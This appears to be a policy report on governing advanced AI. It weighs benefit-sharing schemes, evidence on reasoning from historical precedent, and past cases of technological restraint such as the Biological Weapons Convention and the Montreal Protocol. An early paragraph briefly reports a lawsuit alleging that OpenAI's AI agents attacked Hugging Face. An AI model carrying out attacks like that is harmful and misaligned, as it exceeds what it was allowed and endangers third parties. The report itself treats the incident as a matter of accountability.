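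The Foundation has so far given away only a tiny part of its wealth. According to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing, relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), it awarded about $41 million in 2025 and ended the year with a stake worth about $167 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the Foundation began the year with $14 million and received most of the stake in October. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. Its critics point out that American law would require a private foundation of that size to distribute about 5 percent of its assets, which would be closer to $10 billion. The Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, and fast spending can be wasteful, but its own leaders expect AGI soon, which weakens the case for waiting.

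A lawsuit now bears on the promise to avoid harm. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, creating a public nuisance and breaking the law on unfair business practices. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and no court has tested the allegations.

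California's claims rest on laws that would apply even to a company with no mission. The promise to benefit humanity is much harder to enforce. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting that balance. The attorneys general can enforce the 2025 agreements, but the people AGI is supposed to benefit cannot.

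Its rival Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic (2026) assessed its progress in a public report that lists five goals, one of which is benefits shared by everyone. It reports, for example, that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its updates on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Such cases are real gains if the figures are right, but Anthropic chose them, and they can't show how its benefits compare with its harms or who receives most of the benefits.

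### Plans to share the gains of AI

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020 to make a company's promise binding before the money exists. A company would sign a contract to give away part of any extremely large profits, at a rate that rises with its profits as a share of world output. In their illustration, the company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the part between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the part between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything beyond that.

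If world output were $100 trillion, a company that earned $100 billion would owe nothing. One that earned $2 trillion would owe 1 percent of $900 billion and 20 percent of $1 trillion, or $209 billion. No leading AI company is known to have signed a clause like this, although signing would cost almost nothing today because few companies expect such profits. A company that did become so rich would have a strong incentive to move its profits elsewhere or reopen the contract, and courts might not be powerful enough to stop it.

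The Law of the Sea has a similar rule for oil, gas and minerals that a country extracts from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. The country pays nothing for the first five years of production, then 1 percent of the value of production, rising by a percentage point a year to 7 percent. The seabed authority passes the money on to other members. Governments accepted this in 1982, when such drilling was a distant prospect. The rule is a useful precedent for agreeing on a formula early, but not yet for collecting the money, since no country is known to have made a payment.

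Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, as Hatz describes it, participating governments would regulate the most capable AI at home, share the benefits of AI broadly, and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members. The name comes from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, but the plan is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it attaches conditions to membership.

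It may therefore attract the same complaint. Critics cited by Hatz warn that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the division between rich and poor countries. The club could withhold chips from outsiders immediately, but its members would decide later whether to share the promised benefits, when they already had what they wanted. Outsiders would have more reason to believe the promise if the restrictions lapsed whenever the benefits failed to arrive.

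More recent proposals differ in what they would share. In 2025 Claire Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, distinguished between sharing the resources needed to build AI, such as chips and training, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money made from them. That July the UN Secretary-General suggested a global fund of $1 billion to $3 billion to help poorer countries use AI. It would be much larger than the IAEA's fund but have the same weakness, because no donor would have to pay.

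OpenAI said in 2026 that it wanted to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and the opportunity for a meaningful share in the prosperity AI creates. It has also proposed that several AI companies give the American government 5 percent of their shares, according to Not For Private Gain. If the companies agreed, the American government would get a claim on profits earned from customers all over the world, which might be good for Americans but would hardly benefit all humanity.

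Access to finished systems is the easiest of these to provide, because AI companies already want more users. Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that a future with widely distributed power is safer, and compare the task to making roads and cars safe enough for everyone to drive. But a car's owner can keep driving it whatever the manufacturer decides, whereas an AI company can raise the price of its model, change how it behaves or cut off a whole country. Giving governments the model's weights would solve that problem, but it would also make a dangerous model impossible to recall. INTELSAT offered its members something in between. They relied on a shared service and didn't control the rockets, but they owned part of the network and voted on how to run it.

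## Do people who reason from precedent decide better?

Someone who offers INTELSAT as a model for sharing AI assumes that people make better choices when they reason from past cases. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of that assumption. Most asked whether a precedent changes people's minds, which a short experiment can show. Few tested whether it makes their forecasts more accurate, because that requires comparing the forecasts with what happened.

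### Details that should not matter

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested how easily a precedent can influence advice. He gave 42 political science students an invented crisis, in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour, and asked what the United States should do. The main facts stayed the same, but incidental details varied. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, which recalled Vietnam. Students who read the first version recommended more forceful intervention.

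The name of a briefing room has no bearing on whether an intervention will work. Gilovich found a similar effect among people with experience. In that study, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. These samples were small, though, and the students had little information beyond the page in front of them.

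*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) used real events and larger samples. In two of its four experiments, participants read that the Second World War had resulted from either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich in 1938. They then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory towards Iran over its nuclear programme, and predicted what Iran would do. Participants who applied the lesson of Munich should have expected conciliation to turn out badly, and those who applied the lesson of Versailles should have expected toughness to turn out badly.

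Neither 132 Belgian students nor 392 British adults showed this pattern overall, though it tended to appear among those who knew little about Iran and current affairs. In a third experiment, 361 people predicted how Italy's part in the campaign against Islamic State would go. Beforehand, one group read that American strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998 had provoked the attacks of September 2001, and the other read that the strikes had prevented a worse attack. Ghilani and colleagues report that the first group expected less success, but their table of unadjusted averages shows that group expecting more, so this result needs checking.

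Across all four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 of a standard deviation, or about 3 points on the 200-point scale used for Iran. The effect was three times as large among less informed participants. Officials usually know more than these participants did, which should protect them, but even officials don't know much about a new technology.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Yuen Foong Khong studied officials who had a real war to decide about. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used archives and interviews to examine why President Johnson's administration began bombing North Vietnam in 1965 and then sent large numbers of ground troops. Three precedents mattered most:

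- Munich suggested that giving way to aggression would lead to a bigger war.
- Korea suggested that American troops could save a non-communist government in the south, but also that China might join the war if they threatened the north, as it had in 1950.
- Dien Bien Phu, the siege of 1954 that ended French rule in Indochina, suggested that a Western army would lose.

Khong argues that these comparisons helped officials decide what kind of conflict they faced, how much was at stake, and whether each option was likely to work. This lets him explain the form of the war as well as the decision to fight it. Johnson chose gradual bombing, and later a build-up of troops that stopped short of invading the north. The lesson of Munich would have supported much harsher measures, but the lesson of Korea included a warning about China, which accounts for the restraint.

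The usual objection is that leaders choose a policy first and look for a precedent afterwards. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes political actors who invoke lessons from history to sell policies they support for other reasons, and who sometimes rewrite the history to fit. Khong can reply that Johnson's advisers used the Korean comparison not only in speeches but also in secret memoranda, where they had no public to convince, though they still had to convince the president. Johnson also had a domestic reason to choose a middle course, since he feared that putting the country on a war footing would sink his social programmes in Congress. That fear would explain much the same restraint as the Korean comparison does, and the archival evidence isn't enough to fully separate the two.

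Some officials did test the comparisons, but they were keener to test each other's than their own. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, listed the ways in which South Vietnam differed from South Korea. In Korea the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable government to support, and an ally whose soldiers were willing to fight an open invasion. It had none of these in Vietnam. The differences were critical in Bartha's sense, because a stable ally was part of the reason intervention had worked in Korea. The following June McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, challenged the French precedent that Ball preferred, pointing out that France had been fighting an unpopular colonial war while divided at home.

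Khong thinks that officials generally use analogies badly. However, he studied a war that went badly, and anyone who examines the reasoning behind a disaster will find mistakes. Precedent served officials better in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Robert Kennedy's comparison of a surprise air strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor helped turn his brother towards a blockade.

People also use precedents when they believe they have none. Many American officials saw the seizure of their embassy in Tehran in 1979 as unique, but David Patrick Houghton argues in *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* that analogies may be crucial even then. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, remembered the crew of the USS *Pueblo*, whom North Korea had released in 1968 after eleven months of talks. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, remembered Israel's rescue of hostages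 at Entebbe in 1976. President Carter tried talks first and then a rescue, which failed and killed eight American servicemen.

### Swine flu and the memory of 1918

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Government laboratories found that he had caught a type of virus normally found in pigs, which scientists believed was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. That pandemic had killed more than half a million Americans. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country by the end of the year.

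The virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. The government began vaccinating people in October and had vaccinated more than 40 million by December. It stopped then because some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Investigators later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Ernest May, a historian, used this case in *Thinking in Time* (1986), their book on how officials should use history. Their method starts by sorting what people believe about a situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume. Officials then write down how the present resembles the precedent and how it differs, before they discuss what to do. For swine flu the lists might have looked like this in March 1976:

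| Likenesses to 1918 | Differences from 1918 |
|---|---|
| The virus seemed to be related to the 1918 strain | Nobody had found it outside one army camp |
| Few people under 50 had antibodies to it | Doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed flu |
| It passed from person to person | Companies could make a vaccine before the winter |
| It had killed a healthy young man | It had killed only one of the 200 or more soldiers who caught it |

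Most alarmingly, the 1976 virus resembled the 1918 one, but this did not show that it was equally deadly. It was unclear whether the new virus would spread, and the absence of cases outside Fort Dix became more reassuring every week. But one of the differences favoured action, because there was no effective vaccine in 1918, while in 1976 the government could hope to have one ready in time.

The two lists aren't enough to decide the matter, but they make it easier to see that Ford had two decisions to make. He could order the vaccine at once and wait to see whether the virus spread before giving it to anybody. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory panel, raised this possibility. He asked what evidence would make the panel change its mind about vaccinating everyone, and he never got a proper answer. Neustadt and May were so impressed that they made "Alexander's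 question" part of their method.

The government's health officials replied that influenza can cross a country in weeks, and that in the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 most of the vaccine had come too late. They feared that the same would happen if they kept the vaccine in storage until people fell ill. This worry gained some support in 2009, when another virus from pigs did spread around the world and most of the American vaccine arrived after the autumn peak.

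Judging the decision only by its result is also unfair. Experts later recalled putting the chance of a pandemic at between about 2 and 20 percent, though nobody had made them write down a figure at the time. A programme against a 10 percent risk will look foolish nine times out of ten, even if it is justified. Neustadt and May chose their cases knowing how they ended, and they did not test whether officials who draw up lists decide better than those who don't.

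### Scoring the forecasts

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong ran such a test on a similar method. They worried that people look for an analogy that supports what they already think and then stop looking. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, for example, they relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

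Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, set out a procedure meant to prevent this, with five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and lists the possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably five or more, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can, without yet worrying about how similar they are.
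4. The expert lists likenesses and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and notes which of the possible outcomes is closest to what happened in it.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule, which in this study was to take the outcome of the highest-rated case.

In one completed questionnaire, an expert rated three earlier cases for their similarity to a hostile bid for a telephone company. A bank takeover got 8 out of 10, a merger of government agencies 4 and a merger of two facilities 3. The bank takeover, rated highest, had ended in a sale at about the price first offered, so the rule produced that forecast. The expert did not have to weigh up the three cases or be certain of the answer.

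The test used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised so that experts would not recognise them. Green and Armstrong dropped the answers of anyone who recognised a conflict. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were right.

| Conflict | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile telephone company takeover | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery | 10 | 27 |
| Sports players' pay | 18 | 57 |
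| Employee's grievance | 31 | 36 |
| Investment in a new manufacturing technology | 36 | 38 |
| Appliance sales through supermarkets | 38 | 50 |
| Two countries' dispute over water | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses' pay | 73 | 57 |
| **Average** | **32** | **46** |

Guessing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time, so experts who relied on their own judgement did barely better than chance. Experts who thought of at least two similar cases, and had direct experience of the closest one, were right 60 percent of the time. The published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same three figures.

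Part of the benefit came from the fixed rule. The experts also made their own predictions after completing the exercise, and in 22 cases they contradicted their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent. Years of experience in managing conflicts did not help, and neither did discussing the problem with colleagues.

These results are encouraging, but they come from only eight conflicts. Two of these, the pay dispute in sport and the dispute over water, account for about three-quarters of the total gain. Without them, the average advantage falls from 14 percentage points to about 5. The 60 percent figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so by a simple calculation its margin of error is about 20 points either way.

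Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They mostly asked for structured forecasts in their later appeals, because these took more work and fewer people had returned them. If an expert was asked to use analogies and could think of none, Green and Armstrong counted that forecast as unaided. This slightly raised the unaided score, so it didn't favour their method, but it removed people who could recall no analogies from the structured group. People who can recall two good cases from experience may understand the situation better than people who can't. In that case, an administrator could use the 60 percent result to decide whom to listen to, but it would not show that recalling cases improved anyone's judgement.

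Role-playing was a strong alternative to reasoning from precedent. In related work, Green had students act out a conflict in the roles of the people involved. Their role-plays predicted the real decision 62 percent of the time, although the students had no expertise.

The few other tests of accuracy had mixed results. In a 1994 experiment that Green and Armstrong describe, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 123 people how long they would take to finish a computer assignment. Those who had first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic than the others, and about twice as many of them finished by the time they had predicted. But when three marketing researchers used past promotions to forecast sales of two products, their forecasts were no more accurate than an experienced buyer's.

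The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had an experience similar to that of Buehler's participants. He and some colleagues were designing a school course, and each of them expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced member of the team about comparable projects. The man had just made his own estimate, but he recalled that about 40 percent of such teams had given up and that none had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Someone estimating how long an international treaty on a new technology might take could usefully ask how comparable treaties had fared.

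Whether reasoning from precedent improves decisions is much harder to test for a new era. None of these studies tested forecasts about a rare technological transition, such as the arrival of nuclear energy. The closest of the eight conflicts was about a manufacturer's investment in a new technology, and there the structured method improved accuracy by only 2 points. Pay disputes are common, so an expert can have direct experience of several and learn within months how the next one ends. But hardly anyone advising on AI took part in the nuclear negotiations of 1946, and an outcome such as "international control succeeds" could take decades to score. The method can still make advisers name more than one case and write down the differences, but there is no guarantee that their forecasts would be right 60 percent of the time.

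### Beasts, viruses and public opinion

People often compare a new technology to an old one to win support, and there is more evidence on whether historical analogies persuade than on whether they improve decisions. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president responding to a foreign crisis. When the president justified the policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than when he gave no analogy.

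That is a worthwhile gain for a politician, but the analogy worked no better than other rational reasons, such as the advice of experts. It did work better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling. Blair and colleagues also say that most earlier studies found weak effects or none. They measured support for the policy, which a misleading analogy might have raised just as much.

Even a metaphor can sometimes change which policy people prefer. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about rising crime in an imaginary city. One version called crime a beast preying on the city, and the other called it a virus infecting the city. Both contained the same statistics. About three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed more policing or punishment, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The rest preferred social reforms. Very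 few said the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to reproduce this effect in four experiments published in 2014 and found that the choice of metaphor made no reliable difference. They had added a version with no metaphor and asked for people's preferences both before and after reading the text. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that people's opinions of some of the listed policies had changed since the first study, and they found the effect again after updating the list. If the effect depends on details like these, it is probably small, and it gives little reason to think that a single word can decide a debate about technology.

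Experiments on AI have produced a similar pattern. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues tested the common complaint that words such as "think" and "decide" mislead people about AI. Between January and May 2026 they surveyed Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages, and kept the answers of 815 who passed a comprehension test. Most read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, in versions with or without such words. The wording had little or no immediate effect on what people thought about human control, jobs, safety testing or responsibility for harm. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), whom Hou and colleagues cite, likewise found no overall effect of trust-related language on judgements of AI products.

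Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their views did change substantially, but this doesn't show how much the nuclear comparison contributed, because the articles contained many other warnings. Measuring its effect would require giving two groups the same warnings and including the comparison for only one.

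*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier survey experiment with a nationally representative sample, also found that the content of a message mattered. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots made a difference only when combined with the text.

The largest of these projects is FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), which covers survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The organisation ran them much earlier, between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was new or did not yet exist. It tested ways of explaining that AI can reproduce society's biases, including a comparison with an amplifier that makes a distorted sound louder. This comparison may help people understand how AI works, but it isn't a precedent for how governments should behave.

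All of these AI experiments measured opinions, and none scored them for accuracy. A researcher could test whether a comparison leaves people better informed about questions that already have answers, such as whether a stolen AI model is easier to copy than a bomb, but nobody can yet score people's views on whether humans will lose control of AI.

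## When has restraint over a new technology lasted?

Restraint can mean giving up a technology, limiting who may have it, or pausing until it is safer. It lasts if the states or companies that could break the limit keep to it even when they would gain by breaking it. Researchers can compare the histories of several technologies to look for what the cases of lasting restraint had in common, but they cannot test how the nuclear age, for example, would have gone under different rules.

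### Matching the rules to the technology

In his 2024 RAND report, Vermeer looks for the features of a technology that make rules workable. He scores nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering as follows.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or security risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
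| Hard to enter the field | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical parts that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI takes many forms, so Vermeer doesn't think any of the four histories fits all of it. His advice depends on which kind of AI governments face:

- AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical parts that inspectors can watch may suit an international system like the nuclear one.
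- AI that poses little danger may suit the internet's model, in which private bodies set standards by consensus.
- AI that is dangerous but cheap to build may suit the genetic engineering model, in which researchers and public bodies agree on norms. Governments should be wary of copying the encryption controls.

He adds that rules depend on continuing agreement about the danger, and that speculative warnings about AI are unlikely to produce it.

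Vermeer's advice on cheap and dangerous AI has the weakest support. If people could build such a system on ordinary computers, governments would have no physical part to control, and by his own scores it would resemble encryption more than genetic engineering. He prefers the genetic engineering model because the encryption controls set national security against business and largely failed. But the American rules on recombinant DNA worked through laboratories, organisms and grants, which officials could identify and which someone training a model at home would not need.

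A technology can also move from one of Vermeer's categories to another. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that AI needs, so a government that set up a nuclear-style system would eventually need a second plan.

### What the strongest states have been willing to give up

Restraint has been rarer for weapons. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) sort ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and whether those rules apply to its development, spread or use. For powerful military technologies, they find that only one arrangement between states has a strong precedent. They call it NPT+ because it combines the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with norms for how the few states that keep the technology may use it.

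NPT+ places the fewest demands on the states that could wreck it. They keep their weapons, and most of the checks apply to weaker states and to goods that cross borders. Cheating also matters less than it would under a complete ban, because the tenth state to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

But strong states have to keep caring about the arrangement, and Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that pressure to relax it grows as the danger seems to recede. After the Cold War, Western governments gave up CoCom, their strict controls on exports to communist countries. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides for itself what to export.

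Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Wassenaar Arrangement has a reputation for success. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that reputation. Russia, a member, has used the consensus rule to block updates to its control lists, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling members. Other members have had to coordinate new controls outside it.

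More importantly, Emery-Xu and colleagues know of no clear case in which major powers limited the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and their list of arms control treaties goes back to the mid-nineteenth century. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, but few people at the time thought such weapons would be useful, and the ban covered deploying them rather than developing them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, but those defences did not work well at the time. The United States withdrew in 2002, once the defences had begun to look practical.

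This finding is harder to disprove than it should be. A treaty doesn't count as a counterexample if the weapon was weak, if something else could replace it, or if the limit applied only to deployment, and major powers seldom sign a treaty to which none of these applies. A fair test needs evidence of how much governments valued a weapon before they gave it up. Some of that evidence survives for biological weapons.

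### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. British analysts, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, judged that germ weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". The weapons could also infect the attacker's own side, and they were cheap enough to help poor states catch up with rich ones. The United States and Britain therefore had their own reasons to give them up, and they had nuclear weapons as a substitute.

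The convention gave nobody the power to inspect, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme after signing it. Wasil and colleagues write that Biopreparat, the secret organisation at the centre of the programme, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. It produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities and prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile.

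In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Another senior scientist, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the programme had existed.

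Biopreparat complicates the claim that major powers gave up only what they didn't need. The Soviet Union put tens of thousands of people to work on biological weapons, so it evidently disagreed with Britain about how well the hydrogen bomb could replace them. Restraint lasted in the United States, which had decided for itself that it could do without these weapons. It is not known to have restarted its own programme, even though it had no means of checking what the Soviet Union was doing.

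*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) similarly argues that the United States should exercise restraint over AI for its own benefit, not as a favour to rivals. The history of biological weapons partly supports this, since a state that holds back in its own interest may continue to do so. But that history also suggests that one side's example won't necessarily persuade the other.

Wasil and colleagues instead conclude from Biopreparat that verification is essential. They contrast the Biological Weapons Convention with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. Any member of the chemical treaty can request a "challenge inspection" of another at about 12 hours' notice. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty's executive council can stop the inspection.

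Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft. American officials argued that a country violating the treaty could still hide work at undeclared sites, and they worried that inspectors would learn companies' secrets. These objections were serious, because a vaccine factory and a germ weapons factory can use much of the same equipment.

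Wasil and colleagues describe five security arrangements, three of which have inspectors, and they found a serious case of non-compliance under every one. Their evidence therefore doesn't show that inspections secure compliance. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and Russia used its veto to protect it in the UN Security Council. An Iranian opposition group, rather than the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, although inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Inspectors are therefore most useful for proving a violation that somebody else has reported, and it is up to powerful states to punish it.

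### The Montreal Protocol

Restraint over the chemicals that damage the ozone layer went much better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by around the end of the century. They later agreed to end almost all use of these chemicals. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

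CFCs were an old technology by 1987, so countries were giving up something familiar. Several things made that easier. A few companies made most of the world's supply. The American government calculated that the benefit of preventing skin cancers would far exceed the cost of replacing CFCs. Scientists can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers found rising emissions of a CFC that countries should have stopped producing by 2010. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the Chinese government took action.

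Companies developed substitutes for CFCs partly because of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, mostly stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it seemed likely again. This suggests that governments don't have to wait for a substitute before they act.

Governments also created some of the shared interest that held the Montreal Protocol together. They barred members from trading CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. In 1990 rich countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limit on a chemical the protocol already covers, without new ratification.

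Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) cite the ozone and trade agreements in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* as examples that gained members and became stricter over time. That is unusual, because strict rules tend to put governments off joining. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement of 2015 so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Adding countries also slows the talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs, but in the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The ozone negotiators began with fewer countries and modest cuts, then added members and made the cuts deeper.

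Cihon and colleagues asked whether the world should have one central body for AI or several separate ones. A central body has more political weight and is cheaper for poor countries to take part in, but it is slow to set up, and if it is badly designed, everybody is stuck with it.

The ozone agreement shows one danger of dividing the work among separate bodies. Its rules encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. No single body was responsible for both problems, and members did not agree to cut hydrofluorocarbons until the Kigali Amendment decades later.

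Climate negotiators also copied the ozone agreement's targets and timetables in the Kyoto Protocol, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. The United States never ratified it, and world emissions kept rising. This argument from precedent failed because fossil fuels had far more producers and users than CFCs, and most of their uses had no cheap substitutes.

### Five conditions compared

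Five conditions recur in these histories: agreement that the technology does harm, few actors able to supply it, inputs or products that outsiders can monitor, substitutes for what people give up, and an interest shared by the strongest parties. The table shows whether each condition held in eleven cases, starting with the six in which restraint lasted. "Partly" means a condition held only for some parties or only to a degree.

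| Case | Agreed harm | Few actors | Can be monitored | Substitutes | Shared interest of the strongest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Lasted |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through alliances | Yes | Mostly lasted |
| Ban on nuclear weapons in orbit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lasted |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly lasted |
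| ABM Treaty | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until 2001 | Lasted 30 years |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Lasted as planned |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Secretly broken |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Never adopted |
| Kyoto Protocol | Partly | No | Yes | Few | No | Little effect |
| American encryption controls | No | No | No | No | No | Mostly dropped in 2000 |
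| English bans on exporting machinery | No | Yes, at first | Partly | No | No | Evaded, then repealed |

A shared interest among the strongest parties best distinguishes the lasting cases from the others. It was present in all six, and the ABM Treaty ended when the United States no longer thought the limit served its interest. It is the hardest condition to recognise in advance. People tend to infer it from governments' signing and complying, which makes the explanation circular. The British assessment of germ weapons is useful because it shows what a government wanted before anyone knew how the treaty would turn out.

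Substitutes were at least partly available in every case where restraint lasted, but they were also available for the weapons banned by the Biological Weapons Convention. The most similar treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned weapons that people found equally repellent and that governments could also replace. It has inspectors and a better record, which suggests that monitoring helped. However, governments agreed to it only after the Cold War, and better relations between Washington and Moscow may explain some of the difference. Under the Kyoto Protocol, officials could estimate a country's emissions fairly well from the fuel it burned, but monitoring was not enough to make restraint last.

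Agreement that a technology is harmful is a poor guide to whether restraint will last. Nearly everyone at the United Nations in 1946 agreed that atomic bombs were terrible, and the Soviet Union signed a ban on germ weapons while it was building them. A small number of actors is also weak evidence that restraint will last. England led the world in textile machinery in the eighteenth century and banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but Samuel Slater left for the United States in 1789, having memorized the design of a spinning mill.

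*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses the English bans to argue that technologies with large economic benefits are hard to restrict. That is probably right, but England was protecting its profits rather than preventing harm, so other countries had no reason to help enforce the bans.

Restraint depends on more than the number of actors and their interests. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* reprints part of a 2018 book in which Paul Scharre asks why some weapons bans succeed. He stresses fear of retaliation and a simple rule that everyone can recognise. In the Second World War, Japan used gas on Chinese forces, who had none, but not on enemies who could reply in kind. "No gas" was also an easy rule to understand. Germany and Britain at first tried to avoid bombing each other's civilians, but that limit had no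 clear boundary and soon broke down.

For now, AI has few leading developers and depends on chips that governments could track, but the Baruch Plan failed even though it also dealt with few actors and a material that inspectors could look for. The most capable AI has no obvious substitute, and it isn't clear that the leading states would all prefer a limit.

The chance to monitor AI may not last either. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI even if they later wanted to. According to the paper, limiting training would require governments to move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research into more capable AI or into training models across scattered computers. People could keep using existing models, but if a catastrophically dangerous model appeared, governments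 would also have to monitor every small cluster able to run it.

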